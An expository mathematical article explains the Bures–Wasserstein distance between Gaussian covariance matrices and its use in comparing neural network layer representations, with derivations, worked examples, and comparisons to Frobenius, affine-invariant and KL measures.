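# The Wasserstein distance between Gaussians as a measure of how AI models' representations differ

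## Activations, covariance and transport between distributions

The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the distributions are thought of as two piles of earth of equal weight, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work grows with the amount of earth moved and how far it is moved. Gaspard Monge studied the problem in 1781 with fortifications in mind, and Leonid Kantorovich defined the distance in 1939 while working on production planning. Computing it usually takes an optimisation algorithm, but for two Gaussians (bell curves, in any number of dimensions) an exact formula gives the distance from their means and covariances alone.

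Such a formula is useful to machine-learning researchers, who often want to know how much two neural networks differ internally, for example when they track one network through training or check what a wider architecture changes. Comparing outputs is not enough. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), points out that two models can behave alike while their internal representations differ. If two models behave differently, however, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference in behavior.

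### From activations to two matrices

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer is made up of units, or neurons, and each unit computes one number, called its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. A layer with N units therefore turns every input into a list of N activations, which is a point in N-dimensional space.

The activation matrix X records the responses of a layer of N units to M inputs. Each of its M rows holds the whole layer's response to one input, and each of its N columns holds one unit's responses to all the inputs. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, describe such a matrix as an approximation to the network's input–output mapping on a finite set of points. Any comparison therefore depends on the choice of inputs, and two networks with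 similar activations on holiday photographs may have quite different activations on X-rays.

Here is a toy layer with two units and four inputs.

| Input | Unit 1, raw | Unit 2, raw | Unit 1, centred | Unit 2, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The last two columns show the centred responses, which are the raw responses minus each unit's mean (3 for unit 1 and 1 for unit 2). A constant offset carries no information about which input the network has received, and the next layer can cancel it by adjusting its bias terms. Leaving it in would also mix the mean into measures of variation. The average square of unit 1's raw responses is 11, but 9 of that is the square of its mean and only 2 is variation between inputs. From here on, X is the centred matrix.

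There are two natural ways to multiply X by itself. The first gives the feature covariance,

Σ = XᵀX / M,

an N-by-N matrix with the variance of each unit on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of units off it. The second gives the Gram matrix,

K = XXᵀ / M,

an M-by-M matrix of inner products between the layer's responses to each pair of inputs. Harvey and her co-authors leave out the division by M. Keeping it stops both matrices' totals from growing merely because someone ran more inputs.

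Σ and K can differ enormously in size, yet they have the same non-zero eigenvalues. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose v is an eigenvector of Σ, so that Σv = λv with λ not zero. Multiply by X on the left:

K(Xv) = XXᵀXv / M = X(Σv) = λ(Xv).

So Xv is an eigenvector of K with the same eigenvalue. It cannot be the zero vector, since then Σv would be zero too. By the same argument, Xᵀ maps eigenvectors of K with nonzero eigenvalues to eigenvectors of Σ. Both maps keep independent eigenvectors independent, so each nonzero eigenvalue appears the same number of times in Σ and K. In the toy layer, Σ is diagonal with entries 2 and 0.5, while K is a four-by-four matrix with eigenvalues 2, 0.5, 0 and 0. Both matrices therefore have a trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of 2.5.

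The covariance ellipsoid shows the eigenvalues geometrically. The M centred responses form a cloud of points around the origin, and the ellipsoid is a smooth outline of that cloud. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of Σ, and the half-length of each axis is the square root of the eigenvalue, which is the standard deviation of the responses in that direction. For the toy layer, it is an ellipse with half-lengths of about 1.41 and 0.71. If the two units rose and fell together, the ellipse would be tilted. The ellipsoid is flat in any direction in which the responses never vary. This is common in practice, because the centred responses to M inputs can spread over at most M − 1 dimensions. For a layer of 4,096 units and 1,000 inputs, the ellipsoid has at least 3,097 flat directions.

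### Why subtraction fails between separately trained models

Let Y be the activation matrix of a second model on the same M inputs. Subtracting one matrix from the other is defined only if the two layers have the same number of units. Even then, the order of the units is arbitrary, so the sum of squared differences is not a good measure of how the representations differ.

A standard argument, which Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, set out for networks of any depth, makes this exact. Take a hidden layer that computes σ(Wx), where W holds the incoming weights and σ is a function that acts on each unit separately, and let V hold the weights of the next layer. Now shuffle the units with a permutation matrix P, replacing W by PW and V by VPᵀ. Since σ treats every unit alike, shuffling before σ is the same as shuffling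 after it, and

VPᵀσ(PWx) = VPᵀPσ(Wx) = Vσ(Wx).

Reordering the units within a network's hidden layers, along with their weights, leaves its output the same for every input. *Model Merging* (2026), a thesis on combining trained networks, gives the number of possible orderings as the product of the factorials of the hidden layers' widths. A network with two hidden layers of ten units each has about 13 trillion equivalent versions, and there is no reason to expect training from a different random start to produce the same one.

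The toy layer shows how badly subtraction can mislead. Swapping its two units and subtracting the result from the original gives squared differences that sum to 20. Subtracting a dead layer, which outputs zero for every input, gives a sum of 10. By this measure, the layer is closer to a dead layer than to itself with its units swapped.

In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, each layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews why an engineer can rotate this vector without changing the model's behaviour. If a rotation Q turns x into Qx, and the weights that read from the stream change from W_in to W_in Qᵀ, then W_in QᵀQx = W_in x, so each layer receives the same input as before. The weights that write to the stream are multiplied by Q on the left, so that what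 they add is rotated too.

The extent of this freedom depends on the model's normalisation step, which rescales the stream between blocks. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that in models with the common RMSNorm step, the learned scale factor on each coordinate generally allows only reorderings and sign flips. Folding those factors into the neighbouring weights makes full rotations possible again. Even reorderings and sign flips make coordinate-by-coordinate subtraction unreliable, because coordinate 17 in one saved copy of a model can be minus coordinate 203 in another copy with identical outputs.

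Sweeney found that among models fine-tuned or distilled from the same base, between 96.2% and 100% of coordinates stayed in the same position. Between separately pretrained models, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, he could stably match only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates with his matching procedure. Two checkpoints of one training run, or a base model and its descendant, can therefore usually be treated as having shared coordinates, meaning that each unit plays the same part in both models. For most other pairs, that assumption seems unworkable without some alignment first.

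### Invariance, and what counts as a distance

The usual remedy is to choose a measure that is invariant to reordering the units. A measure is invariant to a group of transformations if applying any of them to either representation does not change the score. Klabunde and colleagues list six groups that appear in the literature: permutations of the units, orthogonal transformations (rotations and reflections, which include the permutations), uniform rescaling, translations, invertible linear maps, and affine maps, which combine an invertible linear map with a translation.

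Making a measure invariant to more transformations can make it less useful, because it cannot distinguish representations that it treats as equivalent. According to the survey, Raghu and colleagues argued for invariance to every invertible linear map because the next linear layer could undo any such map. Kornblith and colleagues replied that when a layer has more units than there are inputs, such a measure treats all full-rank representations as the same, because an invertible linear map can turn any one into any other. They preferred invariance to orthogonal transformations.

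Some researchers think even ignoring rotations is too permissive. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, assume that what individual units respond to may matter, and build a measure that allows matching between units but no rotation. There seems to be no neutral choice of invariance, since the right one depends on which differences the researcher has decided to ignore.

Replacing X by XQ, with Q orthogonal, leaves the Gram matrix K unchanged, since XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The feature covariance Σ becomes QᵀΣQ, whose ellipsoid has the same axis lengths but generally points in different directions. Reordering the inputs leaves Σ unchanged but permutes the entries of K.

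A score can have the right invariance and still be a poor distance. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, require three properties of a metric d:

- d(X, Y) = 0 exactly when X and Y are equivalent under the chosen transformations
- d(X, Y) = d(Y, X)
- d(X, Z) ≤ d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z), the triangle inequality

Predicting one network's activations from another's by linear regression violates symmetry, because the quality of the fit depends on which network is the target. Squared distance on a line violates the triangle inequality, since the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2, but the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4. Williams and his co-authors explain that clustering relies on this inequality. Without it, two networks can both be close to a third but far from each other, so an algorithm may group very different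 networks together. Some popular scores violate the inequality, including centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares Gram matrices, but the Procrustes distance, which compares responses after the best rotation, satisfies it.

### Moving one cloud onto another

In transport theory, we treat the rows of X as a cloud of M points, each with probability 1/M, and ignore which input produced which row. We compare two clouds using a coupling, which specifies how much probability to send from each point of the first to each point of the second. For finite clouds, a coupling is a table of non-negative numbers whose row sums match the masses in the first cloud and whose column sums match the masses in the second. In general, it is a joint distribution of pairs (x, y) in which x alone follows the first distribution and y alone follows the second.

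The 2-Wasserstein distance W₂ comes from the cheapest coupling:

W₂² = the minimum, over all couplings, of the average of ‖x − y‖².

Two piles of two points are enough to see it work. Put the first pile at 0 and 2 on a line and the second at 1 and 5, with half the mass at each point. As Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, shows for piles of this size, a single number s fixes the whole plan:

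| | to 1 | to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| from 0 | s | ½ − s |
| from 2 | ½ − s | s |

The value of s can be anything from 0 to ½. The squared distances are 1 and 25 in the top row and 1 and 9 in the bottom row, so the plan's average squared distance is 13 − 16s. This is lowest at s = ½, where everything at 0 goes to 1 and everything at 2 goes to 5. The average is then 5, so W₂ = √5, about 2.24. Splitting the mass at each point evenly (s = ¼) gives an average of 9, and the crossed plan (s = 0) gives 13. Pairing the points in order is always optimal for squared distance on a line, but points in many dimensions have no such order, so a computer has to search for the best plan.

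Centring removes the difference in means from the squared distance and leaves the rest unchanged. In the example, the piles have means 1 and 3, so the squared gap between the means is 4. Centring moves the first pile to −1 and 1 and the second to −2 and 2, and the squared distance between the centred piles is 1. The two parts add up to 5, the squared distance between the original piles. Peyré proves that this split is exact for any two distributions with finite variance, so anyone who cares about the means can add the squared gap back.

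W₂ is a metric, so it is zero only when two distributions are identical. To prove the triangle inequality, we can move mass from A to B by the best plan, then from wherever it lands in B to C by the best plan between those two. This gives a valid plan from A to C, in which no bit of mass ends up further from its start than the combined length of its two legs. Averaging over all the mass gives the triangle inequality for W₂, which its square does not satisfy in general.

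Measuring ‖x − y‖ between activations requires both clouds to be in the same space with the same axes, so transport between rows does not correct for the arbitrary order of units. The soft matching distance of Khosla and Williams transports columns instead, treating each unit as a point, so it can compare networks of different widths. W₂ between activations also does not depend on which input produced each one. Suppose one network responds to cats with 0 and to dogs with 2, and another does the opposite. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the clouds coincide and W₂ is zero, although the networks respond differently to every animal.

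Exact transport between large clouds is also slow to compute, because the number of steps in standard matching algorithms grows with the cube of M. A Gaussian summary avoids this search by replacing each centred cloud with the Gaussian that has the same covariance. The distance between the two Gaussians, called the Bures–Wasserstein distance, has a closed formula in the two covariance matrices. But the summary discards everything about the cloud except its covariance. For example, responses split evenly between −1 and 1 have the same mean and variance as a standard normal distribution. The summary therefore cannot distinguish a layer that sorts its inputs into two tight groups from one that spreads them out with the same covariance.

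## The closed formula for centred Gaussians

Let A and B be the feature covariances of two layers with shared coordinates. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the centred Gaussians with these covariances is

d²(A, B) = tr A + tr B − 2 tr((A^½ B A^½)^½).

Here tr is the trace, and A^½ is the matrix square root of A. It has the same eigenvectors as A and the square roots of A's eigenvalues, so A^½A^½ = A. The distance d is the Bures–Wasserstein distance.

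The double name reflects two separate origins. Donald Bures introduced the metric in 1969, and physicists use it to compare density matrices, which describe the states of quantum systems and resemble covariance matrices with a trace of 1. The link with transport came later. According to *Generalizing Point Embeddings using the Wasserstein Space of Elliptical Distributions* (Muzellec and Cuturi, 2018), Dowson and Landau proved the formula for Gaussians in 1982. Olkin and Pukelsheim published a proof the same year, and two more followed in 1984, one by Givens and Shortt and one by Knott and Smith.

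Takatsu (2008), in *On Wasserstein geometry of the space of Gaussian measures*, constructed the Riemannian metric that induces the distance. This metric gives a length to every small change in a Gaussian. Bhatia, Jain and Lim (2017), in *On the Bures-Wasserstein Distance Between Positive Definite Matrices*, used matrix algebra to simplify many of the earlier proofs, and most of the derivation below follows their paper.

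### Deriving the formula

Take any coupling of the two Gaussians and draw a pair (x, y) from it, so that x has covariance A and y has covariance B. The squared distance between them expands to

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2xᵀy.

Now average over all pairs. The average of ‖x‖² is the sum of the variances of x's coordinates, which is tr A, and the average of ‖y‖² is tr B. For the last term, let C be the cross-covariance, the N-by-N matrix whose entry (i, j) is the covariance between coordinate i of x and coordinate j of y. The average of xᵀy is the sum of C's diagonal entries, so

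average of ‖x − y‖² = tr A + tr B − 2 tr C.

The first two terms are the same for every coupling, so the expected squared distance between x and y depends on the coupling only through tr C, and is smallest when tr C is largest. If x and y are independent, for instance, C is zero and the expected squared distance is tr A + tr B.

C cannot be arbitrarily large. In one dimension, A, B and C are numbers a, b and c, and c is at most √(ab) because a correlation cannot exceed 1. Substituting this maximum gives a + b − 2√(ab) = (√a − √b)², the squared difference between the two standard deviations.

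In N dimensions, the condition is that no weighted sum of the 2N coordinates of x and y may have negative variance. In other words, the joint covariance matrix, with A and B in its diagonal blocks and C and Cᵀ in the other two, must be positive semidefinite. Bhatia and colleagues use a standard result that this holds exactly when

C = A^½ K B^½

for some contraction K, meaning a matrix that never makes a vector longer. K plays the part of the correlation coefficient. Every such C is available, because the Gaussian with that joint covariance is itself a coupling of the two Gaussians.

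It remains to find the best K. The trace of a product does not change when we move the last factor to the front, so tr C = tr(K B^½ A^½). Write the singular value decomposition of B^½A^½ as U S Vᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with the singular values s₁, s₂, … on its diagonal. Then

tr C = tr(K U S Vᵀ) = tr(VᵀKU S) = s₁k₁ + s₂k₂ + …,

where k₁, k₂, … are the diagonal entries of VᵀKU. Orthogonal matrices preserve length, so VᵀKU is also a contraction and none of its entries can exceed 1. The trace of C is therefore at most the sum of the singular values, and the choice K = VUᵀ reaches this maximum by making every kᵢ equal to 1.

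The singular values of B^½A^½ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of (B^½A^½)ᵀ(B^½A^½), which is A^½BA^½. The singular values therefore sum to tr((A^½BA^½)^½), and substituting this for tr C gives the formula. The formula is symmetric in A and B because swapping them transposes B^½A^½, and a matrix and its transpose have the same singular values.

### The optimal map

When A is invertible, the best coupling of two Gaussians does not split the mass at any point. It sends each x to the single point Tx, where

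T = A^−½ (A^½ B A^½)^½ A^−½.

We can check this by computing the covariances. Since T is symmetric, Tx has covariance TAT. The inner factors cancel, leaving A^−½(A^½BA^½)A^−½ = B, as required. The cross-covariance between x and Tx is AT, and its trace is tr((A^½BA^½)^½), the maximum found above.

In one dimension, T is √(b/a), the ratio of the standard deviations. Altschuler, Chewi and colleagues (2021), in *Averaging on the Bures–Wasserstein manifold*, describe the general T as the matrix geometric mean of A⁻¹ and B, which extends the same expression to matrices. T is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so it only stretches or shrinks the cloud along a set of perpendicular axes. Many other linear maps also turn covariance A into covariance B (B^½QA^−½ does so for any orthogonal Q), but they all move the points further than necessary.

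The argument uses the Gaussian assumption in only one place. The upper limit on tr C depends only on the covariances, and T turns covariance A into covariance B whatever the shape of the distribution. The assumption is needed to ensure that Tx has the target distribution as well as its covariance. This holds for centred Gaussians because a linear map turns a Gaussian into another Gaussian, and a centred Gaussian is determined by its covariance. If x were uniform on a square, Tx would be uniform on a parallelogram and have covariance B, but it would probably not have the target distribution. For distributions in general, the formula therefore gives only a lower bound on the 2-Wasserstein distance.

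If the Gaussians have means m_A and m_B, the full formula is

W₂² = ‖m_A − m_B‖² + d²(A, B),

and the optimal map sends x to m_B + T(x − m_A). Centring drops the first term, but the Fréchet inception distance, a well-known score for image generators, keeps both.

### The path between two covariances

The optimal map also gives a natural way to move gradually from A to B. Let every point travel in a straight line from x to Tx at constant speed. At time t, between 0 and 1, it has reached (1 − t)x + tTx, and the cloud has covariance

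Σ(t) = ((1 − t)I + tT) A ((1 − t)I + tT).

The cloud is Gaussian at every moment, since each position is a linear function of x. Takatsu calls the set of Gaussians geodesically convex, meaning that the shortest path between any two of them contains only Gaussians. The distance from A to Σ(t) is t times the distance from A to B.

This path differs from averaging the matrices entry by entry. In one dimension, the halfway point between standard deviations of 1 and 3 is a standard deviation of 2, so its variance is 4, while the average of the variances 1 and 9 is 5. Bhatia and colleagues prove more generally that the variance along the path is, in every direction, no greater than that of the corresponding blend (1 − t)A + tB.

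The distance also defines an average of several covariance matrices, such as those from training runs that share coordinates. This average, called the barycentre, is the matrix with the smallest mean squared distance to them. No explicit formula is known for more than two matrices in general. However, Altschuler and colleagues proved that a form of gradient descent converges to the barycentre at a rate that does not depend on the dimension, as long as the eigenvalues stay within fixed positive bounds.

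### Two worked examples

Let A be diag(4, 1), the covariance of a cloud with standard deviation 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Let B be diag(1, 4), the same cloud turned through 90 degrees. Then

A^½BA^½ = diag(2, 1) · diag(1, 4) · diag(2, 1) = diag(4, 4).

For two centred Gaussians with covariances Σ₁ = diag(4, 1) and Σ₂ = diag(1, 4), the matrix Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½ is diag(4, 4). Its square root is diag(2, 2), which has trace 4, so d² = 5 + 5 − 2 · 4 = 2 and d is about 1.41. The optimal map from the first Gaussian to the second is T = diag(½, 2), which halves the first coordinate and doubles the second. Halfway along the optimal transport path between them, both standard deviations are 1.5, so the Gaussian's contours are circles.

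This example is easy because A and B commute (AB = BA), which means that their ellipsoids can share a set of axes. Whenever this happens, A^½BA^½ equals AB and its square root is A^½B^½. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the variances along the shared axes, the formula becomes

d² = (√a₁ − √b₁)² + (√a₂ − √b₂)² + …

So for commuting matrices the distance compares standard deviations direction by direction. In the example, one standard deviation falls from 2 to 1 and the other rises from 1 to 2, so the squared changes add up to 2. Some fine-tuning experiments simplify the calculation by keeping only the variances of the individual units, which makes both matrices diagonal and gives the same kind of sum.

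For the second example, keep A = diag(4, 1) but let B be the same cloud turned through only 45 degrees. B then has 2.5 in both diagonal entries and 1.5 in both of the others. The matrices no longer commute, so we need the full formula. Multiplying out gives

| A^½BA^½ | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

For a 2-by-2 matrix M there is no need to find the square root itself. If M has eigenvalues p and q, then (√p + √q)² = p + q + 2√(pq), and so

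tr √M = √(tr M + 2√(det M)).

Here the trace is 12.5 and the determinant is 25 − 9 = 16, so tr √M = √20.5, or about 4.528. The squared distance is 10 − 9.055, which is about 0.945, and d is about 0.97.

A and B have the same eigenvalues in both examples, so a measure that depended only on eigenvalues would give zero each time. The Bures–Wasserstein distance also depends on the directions of the axes. Rotating this cloud by an angle θ gives a squared distance of 10 − 2√(16 + 9cos²θ), which rises from 0 at θ = 0 to 2 at a right angle.

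In the second example, the optimal map T stretches the cloud by a factor of about 1.57 along an axis at 67.5 degrees and shrinks it by a factor of about 0.64 along the perpendicular axis. T is not a rotation, even though we made B by rotating A. Rotating every point through 45 degrees would produce the same distribution, but most points would move much further, and the average squared distance would be about 2.93, three times the minimum.

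Subtracting B^½ from A^½ and summing the squared entries gives 1 in this example, slightly more than the correct 0.945. Bhatia and colleagues show that the two values agree when A and B commute. In general, d is the smallest difference between A^½ and B^½U over all orthogonal matrices U (all unitary matrices in the complex case).

### Comparison with other matrix distances

There are simpler and better-known ways to compare covariance matrices. The Frobenius distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. The affine-invariant distance is the Frobenius norm of log(A^−½BA^−½), where log is the matrix logarithm. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly one distribution stands in for another, and between centred Gaussians Peyré gives it as

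KL(A‖B) = ½ (tr(B⁻¹A) − N − log det(B⁻¹A)).

It is not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the strict sense.

The differences already appear in one dimension. Each row of this table compares a standard deviation in A with one in B.

| Standard deviations | Bures–Wasserstein | Frobenius | Affine-invariant | KL(A‖B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 21 | 0.19 | 0.009 |
| 1 and 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 4.61 | 47.2 |
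| 0.1 and 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 4.61 | 47.2 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | infinite | infinite |

If all the activations in both models double, the covariances grow by a factor of four, and so does the Frobenius distance between them. The Bures–Wasserstein distance only doubles, because it has the same units as the activations, so a raw value of 3 means little unless we know the scale of the layer's activations. The affine-invariant distance and the KL divergence do not change.

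*Regularization of covariance matrices on Riemannian manifolds using linear systems* (Ning, 2018) points out that the affine-invariant distance stays the same when the same invertible linear map is applied to both clouds. The Bures–Wasserstein distance is generally unchanged only by rotations and reflections. Full invariance is attractive if the scale of each direction is arbitrary, but it also means that a direction with almost no variance counts as much as the direction with the most. This seems a serious drawback for activations, since the smallest variances may be little more than noise.

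The last row of the table matters even more in practice. A layer with more units than inputs always has directions with zero variance, so its covariance matrix is singular. The affine-invariant distance and the KL divergence both use inverses, so they are infinite or undefined unless the zero-variance directions of the two matrices coincide and we leave those directions out. The usual fix is to add a small constant to every variance, but then the result depends heavily on the constant. *Large Sample Theory for Bures-Wasserstein Barycentres* (Santoro and Panaretos, 2024) notes that the Bures–Wasserstein formula needs no determinants or inverses. Its value is always finite, and the squared distance from any covariance matrix A to the zero matrix is tr A.

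The formula for the optimal map T can fail when A is singular, because it contains A^−½. No linear map can spread a distribution into more dimensions than it already occupies. Santoro and Panaretos show that a version of T still works if every direction with zero variance under A also has zero variance under B. Even when the map fails, an optimal coupling exists and the distance formula still holds.

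How much a small variance should count depends partly on the purpose of the comparison. *On Riemannian Optimization over Positive Definite Matrices with the Bures-Wasserstein Geometry* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) compares how the Bures–Wasserstein and affine-invariant metrics measure small changes in a matrix. For a tiny change u in a variance λ, the squared length is u²/(4λ) under Bures–Wasserstein and u²/λ² under the affine-invariant metric. If the largest variance in a layer is a million times the smallest, the same tiny change has a squared length a million times greater in the smallest variance than in the largest under Bures–Wasserstein, and a trillion times greater under the affine-invariant metric.

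Han et al. argue that this milder dependence makes the Bures–Wasserstein metric better suited to many optimisation problems with ill-conditioned matrices, meaning those whose eigenvalues differ greatly in size. They also give a counterexample, minimising functions dominated by −log det, for which the affine-invariant metric is better conditioned. The milder weighting has an obvious drawback for comparing networks. If a direction's standard deviation grows from 0.01 to 0.05, it adds only 0.0016 to the squared Bures–Wasserstein distance, even if a later layer amplifies that direction and depends on it.

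### What happens as a direction collapses

The behaviour near zero variance matters when the distance is part of a training objective. In *Hamiltonian JEPA*, Zoabi, Ali and Wolf (2026) used the distance to train a model that learns to plan simulated robot actions from images. The model turns each frame into a code of 192 numbers and learns to predict later codes instead of later frames. Prediction is trivial if every frame gets the same code, so the model can collapse to that solution. To prevent this, they added a penalty equal to the squared Bures–Wasserstein distance between the codes' covariance and a target with variance 1 in every available direction, plus a term for the mean.

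Since the target is the same in all those directions, the two matrices commute, and a direction with standard deviation σ contributes (σ − 1)², up to a constant factor. The slope of this penalty is 2(σ − 1), which tends to −2 as σ approaches zero. The corresponding Frobenius penalty is (σ² − 1)², and its slope, 4σ(σ² − 1), tends to zero. At σ = 0.01, the slopes are −1.98 and −0.04. The Frobenius penalty therefore has almost no effect on a direction whose standard deviation is close to zero, where correction is most needed.

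KL has the opposite problem, because the slope of KL from the code distribution to the target is σ − 1/σ, which is about −100 at σ = 0.01 and steepens without limit as σ approaches 0. Muzellec and Cuturi report that earlier researchers who represented words as Gaussians had to use diagonal covariances because KL is numerically unstable at small variances.

Zoabi and colleagues also tried SIGReg, a penalty based on a statistical test of whether the codes look Gaussian. Its slope also fades near zero. They observed collapse within about 50 to 100 training steps with either SIGReg or the Frobenius penalty. On PushT, a task where the agent pushes a block into position, the model succeeded in 93.3% of 300 trials with the Bures–Wasserstein penalty and 36.7% with SIGReg.

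That is a large gap, but it comes from one task and one architecture. In the PushT comparison, the model planned with a 64-dimensional slice of the code, and the other directions received no training signal except the penalty. The researchers limit their conclusion to this design and do not extend it to models in which SIGReg acts on the same coordinates as the prediction loss.

The distance has a constant slope in the standard deviation σ, but the squared distance has slope 1 − 1/√λ in the variance λ = σ², which is infinite at zero. For this reason, Muzellec and Cuturi warn that the squared distance may not be differentiable for singular matrices. They recommend writing A as LLᵀ and adjusting L, which behaves like a standard deviation. When A is invertible, the gradient of half the squared distance with respect to L is (I − T)L.

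### The cost of computing it

To compute the distance directly, we find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of A to get A^½, multiply out A^½BA^½, and add up the square roots of its eigenvalues. With standard algorithms, each step takes a number of operations proportional to N³. Han and colleagues give the same scaling for the basic operations of both the Bures–Wasserstein and affine-invariant geometries. The Frobenius distance takes only N² operations once the covariances are available.

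For a layer of 4,096 units, calculating the distance takes roughly a trillion arithmetic operations, which a current processor can do in seconds. Computing a covariance matrix from 50,000 inputs takes a similar number of operations, so the distance calculation is rarely the slowest step. Doubling the width, however, multiplies the number of operations it needs by eight. Each matrix occupies about 134 megabytes in double precision at 4,096 units and about 2.1 gigabytes at 16,384.

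When there are fewer inputs than units, we can avoid the large matrices altogether. The cross term depends only on the singular values of B^½A^½, and Peyré shows that other factors of A and B can replace the square roots. Using the activation matrices X and Y as factors gives

tr((A^½BA^½)^½) = the sum of the singular values of XYᵀ/M.

With 1,000 inputs, this is a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, however wide the layer is. The two traces are the sums of the squared entries of X and Y, each divided by M.

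Taking the singular values of XYᵀ/M is also safer numerically because it involves no square roots of near-zero eigenvalues. Rounding errors turn some of the zero eigenvalues of A^½BA^½ into tiny positive numbers, whose square roots are much larger. In single precision, an error of 10⁻⁷ becomes about 3 × 10⁻⁴. For a layer with 4,096 units, 1,000 inputs and a largest variance of 1, such errors can add up to several tenths over all the zero eigenvalues. Double precision reduces the total to around 10⁻⁵.

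## Which covariance matrices can be compared between models

The Bures–Wasserstein formula gives a distance between any two covariance matrices of the same size, even when comparing them makes no sense. For example, diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 4) are √2 apart. If they come from two checkpoints of one training run, variance has moved from unit 1 to unit 2, and the distance measures a real change. But two separately trained networks may have the same two units in opposite orders, in which case the distance reflects only how the units are numbered.

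Researchers can compare two models' feature covariances if the models share coordinates. If the models have processed the same inputs, researchers can instead compare their Gram matrices, which don't depend on the order of the units. If neither condition holds, researchers can compare only the eigenvalues.

### Feature covariances

The feature covariances of two layers are Σ_X = XᵀX/M and Σ_Y = YᵀY/M. The layers must have the same width, and each row of Σ_X must correspond to the same unit as the matching row of Σ_Y. The inputs can differ, even in number, because each matrix is an average over inputs, but the distance then reflects differences in the data as well as differences between the models.

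The two matrices must be in the same coordinates, but those coordinates can be rotated freely. Rotating both clouds by the same Q turns the matrices into QᵀΣ_XQ and QᵀΣ_YQ and leaves the distance between them unchanged. Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, checked this on ten training runs of a small network, measuring how far a hidden layer's covariance moved during training after dividing each covariance by its trace to remove the overall scale. The measurements did not change when Krishnagopal reordered or rotated the layer's 32 units in the same way at every checkpoint and adjusted the output weights to compensate.

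Rescaling individual units did change the distances. Krishnagopal multiplied the units by factors between 0.5 and 2, again adjusting the output weights so that the network's outputs stayed the same. On average, the length of the path through training fell from 2.73 to 2.60, and the distance from start to finish fell from 1.01 to 0.94. The ratio of the two, which is the paper's main statistic, changed by only 2.4% on average. Distances between feature covariances therefore depend partly on the scale of each unit, which the network's behaviour does not determine. A ratio of two distances from the same run seems safer to use than either distance alone.

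Fine-tuned copies of a model usually keep its coordinates too. *AEGIS* (2026) uses the distance to measure how far each layer's activations move from the original during fine-tuning of a model that controls robots from images and instructions. It uses only each unit's mean and variance. For 26 layers of 2,048 units, the paper estimates that full covariances would need more than 2.2 × 10¹¹ operations per backward pass, whereas the diagonal version takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per step.

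Comparing only the diagonals of the covariance matrices misses changes in correlation. Suppose two units each have variance 1, and fine-tuning changes their correlation from 0.9 to −0.9. The diagonal distance is zero because neither variance has changed. The full matrices both have variances of 1.9 and 0.1 along the same two axes, but fine-tuning swaps which axis has which variance. Their squared distance is 2(√1.9 − √0.1)², or about 2.26, which is more than half the maximum of 4 for matrices with these traces.

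### Gram matrices and the Procrustes distance

Separately trained networks can be compared using the Gram matrices K_X = XXᵀ/M and K_Y = YYᵀ/M, because rotating or reordering the units does not change them. Both matrices are M-by-M regardless of how many units the layers have, but the two networks must process the same M inputs in the same order.

A Gram matrix describes how the responses are positioned relative to each other, but not their orientation. The squared distance between the responses to inputs i and j is M(K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij), so the matrix determines every pairwise distance. If two centred sets of responses have the same pairwise distances, a rotation or reflection turns one into the other.

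A more direct way to ignore orientation is to rotate one set of responses onto the other and measure what remains. This gives the Procrustes distance P:

P² = the minimum, over all orthogonal Q, of ‖X − YQ‖² / M,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. Harvey and colleagues proved that P(X, Y) = d(K_X, K_Y), so rotating the responses and comparing the Gram matrices give exactly the same distance.

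The proof has two steps. Start with layers of equal width, and let C = XᵀY/M be the matrix of covariances between the units of one network and the units of the other. Expanding the square gives

‖X − YQ‖² / M = tr K_X + tr K_Y − 2 tr(CQ),

because a rotation does not change the total variance. The best Q is therefore the one that makes tr(CQ) largest. The argument that found the best coupling of two Gaussians applies here too. If C has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, the largest possible trace is the sum of its singular values s₁, s₂, …, which Q = VUᵀ reaches. Hence

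P² = tr K_X + tr K_Y − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …).

The second step is to show that this sum equals the cross term in the Bures–Wasserstein formula, tr((K_X^½ K_Y K_X^½)^½). The squares of the nonzero singular values are the nonzero eigenvalues of CCᵀ = XᵀK_YX/M. Whenever both products exist, FG and GF have the same nonzero eigenvalues, by the same argument that matched the eigenvalues of Σ and K. Moving Xᵀ from the front of XᵀK_YX/M to the back therefore preserves the nonzero eigenvalues and gives K_YXXᵀ/M = K_YK_X. Splitting K_X into K_X^½K_X^½ and moving one factor to the front preserves them again and gives K_X^½K_YK_X^½.

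All these matrices therefore have the same nonzero eigenvalues, s₁², s₂² and so on. The trace of the square root of the last matrix is s₁ + s₂ + …, which completes the proof.

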